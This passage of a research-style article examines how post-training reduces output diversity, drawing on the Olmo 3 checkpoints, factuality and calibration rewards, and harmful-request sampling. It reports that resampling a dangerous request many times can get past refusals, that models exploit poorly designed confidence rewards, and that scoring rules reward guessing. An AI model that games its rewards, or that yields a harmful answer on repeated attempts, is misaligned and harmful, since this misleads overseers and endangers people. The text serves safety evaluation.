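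On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, a factor of 1.1 worked best when the model made more than 100 attempts. Omura and colleagues conclude that the factor should be slightly below 1 for tasks with one precise answer and above 1 for tasks that reward variety. They list the need to adjust the factor as a limitation and suggest automating the search for each task. But a general assistant gets both kinds of task from the same user, sometimes in the same conversation.

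### Can a single setting be selective?

The two prompts from the start of this section give a simple test of the weight on entropy. We change only that weight and keep β at 0.1, the factual gap at 0.5 and the typical plot's unearned bonus at 0.2.

| Entropy weight α | Probability of the right answer | Entropy over the four plots |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 (H-DPO with a factor of 0.9) | 0.998 | 0.52 |
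| 0.1 (standard RLHF and DPO) | 0.996 | 0.62 |
| 0.2 (SPL with a ratio of 2) | 0.913 | 1.15 |
| 1 (SPL with proportional preferences) | 0.479 | 1.38 |

Raising α restores variety to the stories but makes the factual answer less reliable. Going from α = 0.1 to 0.2 recovers most of the lost entropy but raises the error rate from 0.4% to 9%. At α = 1, the stories are almost evenly spread, and the probability of the right answer falls below the 60% it had before tuning, because the formula flattens the reference model's preference for the correct answer along with its preference for certain stories.

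The entropy weight α is the same for both prompts, so only the rewards can make tuning narrow the answers to one and not the other. A single α works if the reward gaps between right and wrong answers are much larger than α and the gaps between equally acceptable answers are much smaller. The factual gap in the example, 0.5, is too small. Under the standard assumption about preferences, it means that only 62% of raters chose the right answer. If 99% had chosen it, the gap would be 4.6. Even at α = 1, the model would then be right 98% of the time, and the stories would still be almost evenly spread.

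Raters could plausibly agree that strongly on the capital of Australia, but much less plausibly on the target of a cancer drug, where most of them cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% disagreement rate between raters in HH-RLHF and suggest that much of it is random noise, which would make it useful to overweight majorities somewhat. A developer who sets the entropy weight low enough to suppress that noise will also suppress real differences in taste, unless the reward model can distinguish those differences from noise.

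## Olmo 3: where diversity was lost and how much of the loss was errors

The odds formula describes the result of perfect training, but it can't be used to work out how much variety real training removes, or at which stage. The most detailed measurements come from Olmo 3, a family of open models, though there was earlier evidence that tuned models repeat themselves.

### Sameness within and between models

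Kirk and colleagues found in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023) that RLHF helps a model handle unfamiliar prompts better than SFT does, but also makes its output less diverse. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured diversity both in the model's token probabilities and in its finished answers, and reported that SFT and reward-based tuning affected the two differently.

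In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots and sampled 50 answers to each from more than 70 models. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same prompt had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Jiang and colleagues also asked 25 people to judge each answer. Reward models matched the human ratings less well when people disagreed about answers of similar overall quality, and small errors in reward can remove variety among such answers.

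*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the similarity comes from answering the same prompt. Pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them were above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. In that study, 90% of the answers to a request for a metaphor about time used a river. But people have also compared time to a river for millennia, so a fair test needs human answers to the same prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

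Models from different companies also seem to be growing more alike. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, comparing models that came out at about the same time. When models had to think of unusual uses for everyday objects, the average embedding distance between providers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the 100 *Artificial Hivemind* prompts, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Patel and colleagues took one answer per model for each prompt, so they couldn't measure how much a single model's answers vary.

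*The One-Word Census* (2026), a survey of 105 models, also found that successive releases drifted towards common answers, but the newest Claude models moved back towards less common ones. A later release can also be less repetitive. DeepSeek's v3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 of 96 categories, such as languages or dances, while v3.2 did so in 7.

None of these comparisons of finished models shows which stage of training caused the sameness.

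### Thirteen versions of one model

The developer of Olmo 3 published checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved after each stage of training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, by three researchers at the University of Sheffield, compares 13 of these checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters. They include the base model and three lines of models that start from it.

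The Think line learns to reason step by step before answering. It went through SFT on about 2.3 million examples from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The Instruct line answers directly. It went through the same three stages, but its SFT started from the Think SFT model and added about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. DPO is therefore the only preference tuning in the comparison.

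The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt with the same settings, usually for 500 prompts per task. The 15 tasks covered summaries, programming, reasoning, instructions, stories and contested questions. Their main measure was the average embedding distance between answers to the same prompt, excluding any reasoning before the final answer. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's distance.

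| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share of base diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The average embedding distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the finished Think model and 0.11 in Instruct. The models' wording did not become more uniform in the same way. On stories, a measure of varied word sequences rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

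Diversity rose during Instruct's SFT, from 38% of the base model's level to 62%. The −38 for that stage is relative to the base model, so it doesn't show that the additional SFT restored some of the diversity earlier SFT had removed. The researchers attribute the increase to the broader sources, although retraining a narrowed model could itself have had an effect.

The researchers also tested whether reasoning first causes the sameness, by making the Think models answer without it at inference time. On most tasks the answers remained about as similar. For CNN and Daily Mail news articles, however, the distance between the finished model's summaries rose from 0.09 to 0.22, which contradicts the researchers' conclusion that diversity does not recover on any task. The quality of these summaries also dropped sharply. An AI judge preferred them to the reference summaries 50% of the time, down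 from 98%.

### Why DPO removed more from Instruct

DPO reduced Instruct's diversity by 23 points and Think's by only 4, partly because SFT had left Think with less diversity to lose. The odds formula shows how this can happen. Suppose tuning multiplies the odds of one of two answers by 7.4. If that answer starts at 50%, the chance that two samples differ falls from 50% to 21%, a drop of 29 points. If it starts at 95%, the chance falls from 9.5% to 1.4%, a drop of 8 points.

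This doesn't explain the whole difference. DPO also removed about 37% of the remaining diversity in Instruct, compared with about 10% in Think. In the example, by contrast, the model that starts with less variety loses the larger share. The researchers suggest, but did not directly test, that DPO changes little in a model that SFT has already narrowed because the better and worse answers in a training pair both lie close to the model's usual answer. The preference pairs also differed, since Instruct's included longer conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model.

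DPO's effect varied widely between tasks. In Instruct, it removed 53 points of the base diversity on news summaries and 63 on questions about what a program does, but only 9 on stories and 11 on contested questions. SFT had already removed 49 points on stories and 65 on contested questions. On the GSM8K maths problems, DPO increased diversity by 21 points.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer good answers

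Embedding distance can fall because a model makes fewer mistakes or because it gives fewer kinds of good answer. The Sheffield researchers separated these effects on six tasks where a program can check the answers. They measured the distance over all 16 answers, then over the correct ones alone, using only prompts with at least two correct answers.

On GSM8K, the distance over all answers fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the finished Think model, a drop of 0.121. The distance over correct answers fell from 0.135 to 0.050, a drop of 0.085. The second drop is about 70% of the first, so by this measure about 70% of the loss came from narrowing among correct answers and 30% from the removal of errors. The share of correct answers rose from 52% to 93% over the same stages.

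| Task | Share of loss from narrowing, as reported | Share calculated from the published distances |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable requirements) | 83% | 91–95% |
| Maths, three tasks | 57–64% | 60–71% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% | 62–65% |
| HumanEval (programming functions) | under 10% | about 10% for Instruct |

The last column uses the finished Think and Instruct models, except where it names only Instruct. The reported figures differ somewhat from this column, and for MBPP the two lead to opposite conclusions about whether most of the loss was errors. The HumanEval result is also less secure than it looks. The base model solved only 14% of the 164 problems (about 23) at least once in 16 attempts, and the calculation needs two correct answers to each problem. The finished models solved many more, so their averages cover a different set of problems from the base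 model's.

Despite these problems, this split is the key measurement of whether tuning is selective. Two training methods could each halve the distance between answers, one by removing wrong answers and the other by removing correct alternatives, and only the split would show the difference.

Losing diversity among correct answers may not matter to someone who needs one solution to an algebra problem, but variety helps when a system samples several solutions and takes a majority vote. The Think model without its reasoning and an RL-Zero model trained on maths each solved about 49% of the algebra problems at the first attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as diverse, and voting improved its accuracy by 15 percentage points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

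IFEval is closer to the cases where users want alternatives, because a program checks requirements such as length or format but the content can often vary. Most of the diversity lost on IFEval came from answers that met the requirements. Some of those answers may have been poor, because the program doesn't measure how well they were written.

The reported shares compare the base model with fully post-trained models, so they don't isolate the effect of preference tuning. The published results also let readers directly compare Instruct just before and after DPO.

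| Task | Correct answers, before and after DPO | Distance over all answers | Distance over correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 73%, 77% | 0.105, 0.141 | 0.098, 0.137 |
| Algebra | 56%, 51% | 0.132, 0.071 | 0.110, 0.067 |
| Geometry | 26%, 23% | 0.179, 0.096 | 0.140, 0.082 |
| IFEval | 79%, 79% | 0.172, 0.154 | 0.171, 0.155 |
| MBPP | 32%, 33% | 0.111, 0.073 | 0.098, 0.059 |
| HumanEval | 63%, 73% | 0.112, 0.095 | 0.109, 0.095 |

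On algebra and geometry, DPO nearly halved the distance between answers while accuracy fell slightly, so fewer mistakes can't explain the greater consistency. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards then raised accuracy to 71% on algebra and 43% on geometry, and changed the distance much less. The results on HumanEval were closer to the ideal, because accuracy rose by 10 points with only a modest loss of variety among correct programs. On GSM8K, both accuracy and variety increased.

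DPO improved other aspects of quality. The AI judge preferred Instruct's news summaries to the references 20% of the time before DPO and 95% after. A developer might accept less varied summaries for that gain, but the maths results show that DPO can also reduce variety without improving accuracy.

### Contested questions and stories

PRISM, a set of prompts that includes questions about values and controversial topics, had one of the largest losses. The average distance fell by 78%, from 0.408 in the base model to about 0.09 in both finished models, and SFT caused most of the loss in both lines. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the distance fell by 79% for Think, and majority voting made the answers less accurate.

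These figures don't show which opinions disappeared. A second measure used a classifier to estimate how often answers contradicted one another. Values above 1 mean contradiction outweighs agreement. On PRISM, the base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. The researchers could not tell whether Think's contradictions came from different viewpoints or from incoherence. The measure also misses views combined within one answer.

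The finished models wrote much better stories than the base model, but with much less variety. The judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The Vendi score, which uses embeddings to estimate the effective number of different answers, fell from 6.9 to 2.6 out of a possible 16. This drop suggests that a user asking repeatedly would get far fewer kinds of story, although the score doesn't count plots directly.

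Most of this change also happened before preference tuning. After SFT, Instruct already won 93% of comparisons with the base model, and its Vendi score had fallen to 3.2. Preference tuning with DPO then added a little quality, raising the win rate to 97%, and removed some of the remaining variety, lowering the Vendi score to 2.8.

RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety on stories, but the judge preferred its stories only about half the time. On GSM8K, the six RL-Zero models were right 50% to 61% of the time on the first attempt, against 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. They also followed IFEval's instructions much less reliably than the other finished models. On many tasks, RL-Zero left both quality and diversity close to where they started, so its 93% retention doesn't show that reinforcement learning can match the other finished models' quality without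 narrowing the answers.

### What the Olmo comparison cannot settle

The 13 models are all from one family and the same size. The researchers call the link between SFT data and diversity a correlation, because the Think and Instruct lines differ in more than their data. For example, Instruct started from a Think checkpoint, and its training examples contained no reasoning steps. A firmer test would change only the variety of the SFT examples.

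Other experiments cover parts of that test. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) compared models trained on varied reasoning examples with models trained on examples similar to one another, then put both through the same reinforcement learning. Correct answers varied more in wording after training on the varied examples, though the experiment did not count different lines of reasoning. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) changed the amount of SFT. Very long training reduced token entropy from 0.184 to 0.024 but raised accuracy on maths problems only from 15.2% to 15.8%. Both results support the view that SFT strongly affects how much variety later stages inherit, but neither experiment tested preference tuning.

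The Olmo tasks also include no direct test of dangerous requests, so even perfectly separating errors from good answers on these tasks would not show whether the model refuses such requests consistently.

### Helpfulness, safety and diversity in a new domain

*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, compared preference-tuning methods with more control over the training. The researchers started from the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B, trained them on one kind of material and tested them on another. For summarization, they trained on Reddit posts and tested on news articles. For helpfulness, the shift was from engineering to cooking, and for safety it was from cybercrime to violence and physical harm.

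Adding DPO nearly halved the diversity of Llama's summaries as measured by embedding distance, from 0.46 after SFT on the Reddit material to 0.24. An AI judge preferred the model's Reddit summaries to human-written ones 60% of the time after SFT alone and 90% after DPO was added. The quality gains carried over to a new domain, news articles, where the judge's preference rate rose from 36% to 58%.

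The researchers also tried pseudo-labelling, in which a larger model supplies answers in the new domain and training treats them as better than the original ones. With DPO and two related methods, diversity fell to between 0.07 and 0.08. GRPO and PPO, another reinforcement learning method, kept it at 0.25 and 0.22. About 10% of the DPO model's summaries followed one template, beginning with "The article discusses" and going on to what the author argued or advised. The rate was nearly the same in the larger model's summaries, but only about 0.2% in human ones. Both SFT and preference tuning used the larger model's answers, so the result doesn't show how much of the sameness each stage caused.

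Pseudo-labelling greatly improved safety. For Llama, every preference method except PPO produced more than 95% safe responses to requests in the new harm category. But SFT on the larger model's answers, without preference tuning, brought Olmo to 96%. DPO then reduced this to 63%, while KTO, which learns from answers labelled desirable or undesirable instead of from pairs, kept it above 95%. Without SFT or pseudo-labelling, KTO raised Olmo's safe responses in the new category from 48% to 76%, so preference tuning can also reduce harmful answers on its own.

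The gains in helpfulness were smaller. Llama's answers to cooking questions won 60% of comparisons after SFT on engineering questions and 61% after DPO. Pseudo-labelling raised the win rate to about 76%, with or without DPO.

Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity only on Llama's summaries and trained separately for summaries, helpfulness and safety. Their results show that preference tuning can improve safety in one setting and reduce variety in another, but not whether a single model can become safer and still offer different stories or ideas.

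## Factual questions asked many times

In Olmo 3, DPO made answers to algebra and geometry problems much more alike without making them more accurate. The same can happen with factual questions, where the answers may agree and all be wrong.

### What lower entropy does to right and wrong answers

The table below gives a model's answer probabilities for four factual questions. Suppose training makes the model more consistent without teaching it anything, by raising each probability to the fifth power and rescaling the results to sum to one. Sampling whole answers at temperature 0.2 would have the same effect.

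| State of the model | Right answer before | Wrong answers before | Right answer after | Entropy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable and right | 0.90 | 0.05, 0.05 | over 0.999 | 0.39, 0.00 |
| Stable and wrong | 0.05 | 0.90, 0.05 | under 0.001 | 0.39, 0.00 |
| Unstable, right answer most common | 0.50 | 0.30, 0.20 | 0.92 | 1.03, 0.31 |
| Guessing | 0.18 | 0.28, 0.18, 0.18, 0.18 | 0.08 | 1.59, 1.04 |

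Entropy falls in every row, but accuracy improves only where the right answer was already the most common. Most of the gain comes from the unstable model that was right half the time. When the model is guessing, the change makes its most common guess even more common and removes some of the disagreement between answers that could have shown the user it was guessing.

Majority voting, which returns the most common of several sampled answers, has a similar effect. On the GSM8K maths problems, voting over 16 samples raised the Olmo 3 base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, voting lowered the model's accuracy from 10.0% to 8.6%. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reports that voting lowered TruthfulQA accuracy for all 13 of its checkpoints, and explains that the most common answer is often the misconception.

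The same questions give a direct look at preference tuning, because the results include the models just before and after DPO.

| Olmo 3 checkpoint, TruthfulQA | Single answer right | Majority vote right | Right at least once in 16 | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.0% | 8.6% | 28.5% | 3.8 |
| Instruct before DPO | 9.4% | 7.2% | 24.0% | 3.4 |
| Instruct after DPO | 8.2% | 6.7% | 20.8% | 2.0 |
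| Think before DPO | 9.7% | 7.0% | 21.5% | 1.8 |
| Think after DPO | 7.0% | 6.6% | 13.8% | 1.5 |

DPO made the answers more alike in both the Instruct and Think lines, and none of the accuracy figures improved. Instruct's single-answer accuracy fell by only about ten questions out of 817, which could be chance. The share of questions that Think answered correctly at least once fell from 21.5% to 13.8%, which is less likely to be chance. On these questions, DPO seems to have removed some of the right answers along with the wrong ones.

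Repeating a prompt word for word also misses some instability, because a model can give ten identical answers to one wording and a different answer to another. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to reword questions so that other models would answer them wrongly, without changing the questions' meaning. They tested only questions that each model had first answered correctly. On a set of simple factual questions, a single rewording led GPT-5 to a wrong answer about 10% of the time, and at least one of five rewordings did so about 26% of the time. For Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, the figures were 37% and 74%. Everyday rewording should cause fewer errors, since the rewording model was trained to produce them.

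### Preference tuning for accuracy

Preference tuning can make answers truer if the preferences track truth. The approach goes back to *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, in which Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) used DPO to train Llama models with 7 billion parameters. For each prompt, they sampled several short biographies of a well-known person or several answers to a medical question. GPT-3.5 split each text into individual claims, and a smaller model checked the claims against Wikipedia. The researchers then paired the texts and labeled the one with the larger share of supported claims as preferred.

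They also tried a version without Wikipedia. This version turned each claim into a question, sampled 20 answers from a Llama model, and scored the claim by the share of samples that gave the most common answer. The table shows the results for Llama 2, with average numbers of claims per text.

| Llama 2 7B | Biographies: right and wrong claims | Share right | Medical answers: right and wrong claims | Share right |
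|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 12.2, 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8, 6.8 | 63.5% |
| DPO, Wikipedia check | 17.1, 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5, 3.5 | 78.3% |
| DPO, self-agreement | 11.3, 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4, 4.8 | 70.4% |

With the Wikipedia check, the model made fewer mistakes and gave more correct information. Human fact-checkers found a similar improvement in Llama 1, where the share of correct claims in biographies rose from 58% to 85%. This is good evidence that preference tuning itself can reduce factual errors, because the comparison is with the same model after SFT.

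The self-agreement version is less reliable. For the four questions in the first table, its scores would be about 0.90, 0.90, 0.50 and 0.28. It can steer a model away from guesses, but it scores a wrong answer as highly as a right one if the model repeats it as consistently. In the biographies, errors fell by 60% and the number of right claims also fell slightly, as would happen if the model mainly learned to leave out claims it was unsure of. On medical questions, the Llama 1 model trained this way made 6.9 errors per answer, up from 6.3, although its share of right claims rose a little.

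Tian and colleagues did not measure whether repeated answers became more alike. But in their study, GPT-4 judged the Wikipedia-trained Llama 1 model less conversational than the SFT model on 78% of questions, so training a model to be factual can also affect how it writes.

### Why guessing pays

Training for accuracy doesn't teach a model to say "I don't know." Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute this to how most benchmarks score answers. A right answer gets one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both get zero. A model whose best guess has a 28% chance of being right averages 0.28 points by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so developers who optimize for these benchmarks reward guessing.

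"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. More consistency would not have helped, because the model had no right answer to repeat.

Some guessing of this kind is hard to avoid after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The bound applies to arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern a model could learn. A model can always avoid these errors by abstaining, and Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalizing abstention. They argue that adding a few specialized hallucination tests will not be enough while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

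Penalizing wrong answers discourages a model from guessing when it is unsure. If a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1, then a guess with probability *p* of being right earns 2*p* − 1 on average, which beats abstaining only when *p* is above 50%. If abstaining earns *a* instead of 0, the threshold becomes (1 + *a*)/2, so with a reward of 0.4 for abstaining, the model should answer only when it is at least 70% sure.

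*TruthRL* (2025) uses the 1, 0, −1 version with GRPO. When a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer, a reward for correctness alone gives both the same score, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. With three levels, the abstention scores higher and becomes more likely. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varies the reward for abstaining and reports that moderate values greatly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

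But a model can also learn to abstain from everything. *KARL* (2026) traces this failure to the way GRPO compares answers within a group. Suppose a hard question produces three wrong answers and one abstention, with rewards of −1, −1, −1 and 0. GRPO gives the abstention a training signal of +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58. Changing the reward for abstaining to −0.5 leaves these signals the same, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. The size of this reward matters only in groups that also contain a right answer. Early in training, groups with only wrong answers and abstentions can dominate, and the model abstains more and more. Once every answer in a group is an abstention, the rewards are all equal and the group provides no training signal.

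A reward for correctness alone has the opposite problem. In *KARL*'s experiments, it improved accuracy but eliminated abstention and left many false answers.

These methods check answers against known solutions, so they are not preference tuning, but their lesson also applies to it. If a reward model gives a confident guess and an admission of ignorance the same score, the model trained with it will not learn when to abstain.

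### Rewarding honest confidence

Instead of choosing between an answer and an abstention, a model can answer and say how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to do this with a method called RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probability forecasts.

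If an answer has probability p of being right, the average penalty is smallest when q equals p, and equals p(1 − p) there. The average reward is then p − p(1 − p), or p². This reward grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

| Chance that the answer is right | Reward for correctness alone | RLCR reward, honest confidence | RLCR reward, claiming 100% |
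|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 28% | 0.28 | 0.08 | −0.44 |

Logarithmic loss also encourages honest probabilities, but in this formula it can reward deliberate mistakes. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, would earn 0. Damani and colleagues prove that a bounded penalty such as the Brier score avoids this problem. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models exploit badly designed confidence rewards in practice, and that they lose accuracy mainly on harder questions as a result.

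Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often lack evidence. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy after answers are sorted into ten groups by confidence.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
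|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness alone | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error while losing less than one point of accuracy. On the other datasets, ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse than the base model's, much as DPO made Slocum and colleagues' model overconfident. RLCR's calibration error on those datasets was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for ordinary reinforcement learning, but that is still too high for a user to rely on its stated confidence.

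In theory, RLCR also makes agreement between samples a poor sign that a model knows the answer. Its best policy is to give the most probable answer every time, even when that answer has only a 28% chance of being right. Semantic entropy would then be zero for every question, and users would have to rely on the stated confidence to identify guesses. Damani and colleagues did not report the entropy of the answers, but they compared stated confidence across samples. RLCR models gave more similar confidence when different lines of reasoning reached the same answer, and less often gave high confidence to contradictory answers.

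More recent methods keep this basic design but change where the confidence comes from. *RL-ARC* (2026) has the model report its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) replaces the reward based on correctness labels with one based on entropy, which it first calibrates as a measure of uncertainty. Without that calibration, a wrong answer that the model gives consistently would count as certain knowledge.

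### How training can make mistakes permanent

Modern reasoning models often propose several facts before answering, then retract some of them. When GRPO rewards a right final answer, it makes the model more likely to produce the whole text, including any false statements made before the answer.

In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) tested whether models remember these statements. They trained six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families on questions about stories and general knowledge. About 25% to 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false claim. The researchers turned such claims into multiple-choice questions and compared how often each model chose the false claim before and after the training step that had rewarded it.

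On average, models chose the rewarded false claims 4.83 percentage points more often. The increase was only 0.17 points for false claims they had made about questions outside the training set, so a general rise in confidence cannot explain the result. Retracting a claim barely affected how well the model remembered it. The models also became less likely to reject the claims. When "None of the above" was the correct option, they chose it 7.23 points less often after the training step.

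The effect was strongest on hard questions, possibly because GRPO gives right answers a larger signal when they are rare. A right answer gets +2.65 if it is the only one in eight, but +0.58 if six of the eight are right. Any false claim that accompanies a rare right answer is therefore reinforced much more strongly. A KL penalty with β = 0.001 reduced the increase by only about half a point on the story questions.

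Choosing a false claim from a list differs from volunteering it in conversation, but the models also became more likely to generate the rewarded claims, and later training did not generally reverse the effect. Atmakuru and Goyal studied outcome rewards, not preference tuning on human judgments. However, a reward model that sees only the final answer would also fail to penalize false claims elsewhere in the response.

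### Adding variety to expose errors

If a model repeats the same mistake in every sample, disagreement between samples can't reveal it. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Llama 3 8B gave the same wrong answer in all ten runs for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The researchers responded by training for more variety.

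Each of their DPO pairs contains two lists of answers to the same question. The preferred list gives the right answer in several different wordings, and the rejected list repeats it in nearly the same words. The training therefore never rewards a change in meaning. They hope the model's answers will vary only in wording when it has learned the answer, and also in facts when it hasn't. A separate SFT version trains the model on several wordings of each right answer.

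Results from the SFT version support this idea. It raised semantic entropy overall, but more for wrong answers than for right ones. With the detector set to accept 80% of right answers, the share of hallucinations it missed fell from 33.7% to 19.0% on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, and from 30.3% to 22.4% on SQuAD.

For Llama 3, DPO made wrong answers easier to detect without reducing accuracy. On the general-knowledge set TriviaQA, the chance that a wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a right one rose from 78% to 82%, while accuracy went from 69.3% to 69.5%. The SFT version lowered accuracy on the same questions to 60.8%. However, DPO slightly worsened detection for Mistral on SQuAD.

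These accuracy figures come from one answer per question at a temperature of 0.05, while the entropy figures come from samples at 0.8, so they don't show whether the model gives more false answers at the higher temperature. The method is useful to a system that draws several samples and checks them before replying, but not to a person who is shown a single unchecked answer, because they can't see that the samples disagree.

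### Rewarding consistency itself

Training can also reward agreement directly, without checking whether the answers are right. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, did this for agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks over several steps. They ran an agent repeatedly on the same task and used a language model to judge whether the actions at each step agreed. Equivalent actions scored 0, contradictory ones 1 and unclear cases 0.5. They trained a separate network to predict the total future disagreement, with later steps counting for less, and used GRPO to reward the agent for keeping that prediction low.

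In seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark, task progress varied less between runs, relative to its average. The largest reduction, about half, was for Qwen2.5-3B on the ToolSandbox benchmark, where average progress also rose. On one task in the remaining combination, the agent became more consistent mainly by failing more often: its average progress fell from 0.375 to 0.125, and the standard deviation fell from 0.518 to 0.354.

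On ToolSandbox, the larger Qwen2.5-7B made slightly more progress on average after training, but the share of runs it completed successfully fell from 29.7% to 25.0%. Rewarding low semantic entropy at each step reduced this to 23.4%. With only 64 runs per model, these drops from the original rate amount to three or four runs, so they are weak evidence of harm and no evidence that consistency improves success.

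Abichandani and colleagues suggest that the agents avoided learning to fail every time because they started out reasonably competent. This matches the first table in this section, where extra consistency helps only if the right answer is already ahead. Adding a reward for progress made both consistency and performance worse in their test, though it seems an obvious safeguard. They suspect the reward came too rarely to guide individual steps.

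### What to aim for

On factual prompts, a model should be accurate and honest about its uncertainty. When it has a good chance of being right, it should give the most probable answer every time, so low semantic entropy is a sign of success. When it is guessing, it should consistently abstain or state low confidence, which also produces low entropy. However, a model that repeats a misconception has low entropy too. A fall in entropy is therefore an improvement only if the model also gives fewer wrong answers and does not achieve this by refusing questions it could have answered.

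Preference tuning can move a model towards this target when its answers are checked against an outside source, as Tian and colleagues did with Wikipedia. Agreement among the model's own answers is easier to obtain as a training signal and can discourage guesses, but it cannot correct a wrong answer that the model gives consistently.

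## Harmful requests asked many times

Most people who ask a model a factual question see one answer, so the average error rate describes their risk fairly well. Someone with a dangerous request can ask many times and needs only one harmful answer. If a model refuses 99% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

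| Chance of a harmful answer per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

An average refusal rate also doesn't show how failures are spread across prompts. Suppose models A and B each refuse 99% of the time on a test of 1,000 harmful prompts. Model A has a 1% chance of answering each prompt on each attempt, while model B always refuses 990 prompts and always answers the other ten. After 100 attempts at every prompt, model A has answered about 630 of them at least once. Model B has answered only ten, and its developer could have found all ten by running the test once.

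*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes an experiment on this scale.

In a 2026 paper, researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful queries. Llama 3.1 8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the queries when it gave one greedy answer to each. With 10,000 samples at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. Across the tested models, the number of affected queries rose 6- to 60-fold. These counts depend heavily on the automatic judge, since a judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would mark 63% of the queries as having a harmful answer even if every answer were safe.

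Developers can't sample every prompt thousands of times, but they can extrapolate from smaller tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the probability that each query produces an unwanted behavior. The highest probabilities in a test grow predictably with the number of queries, which let the team forecast failures for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they tested.

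### How often the decision changes

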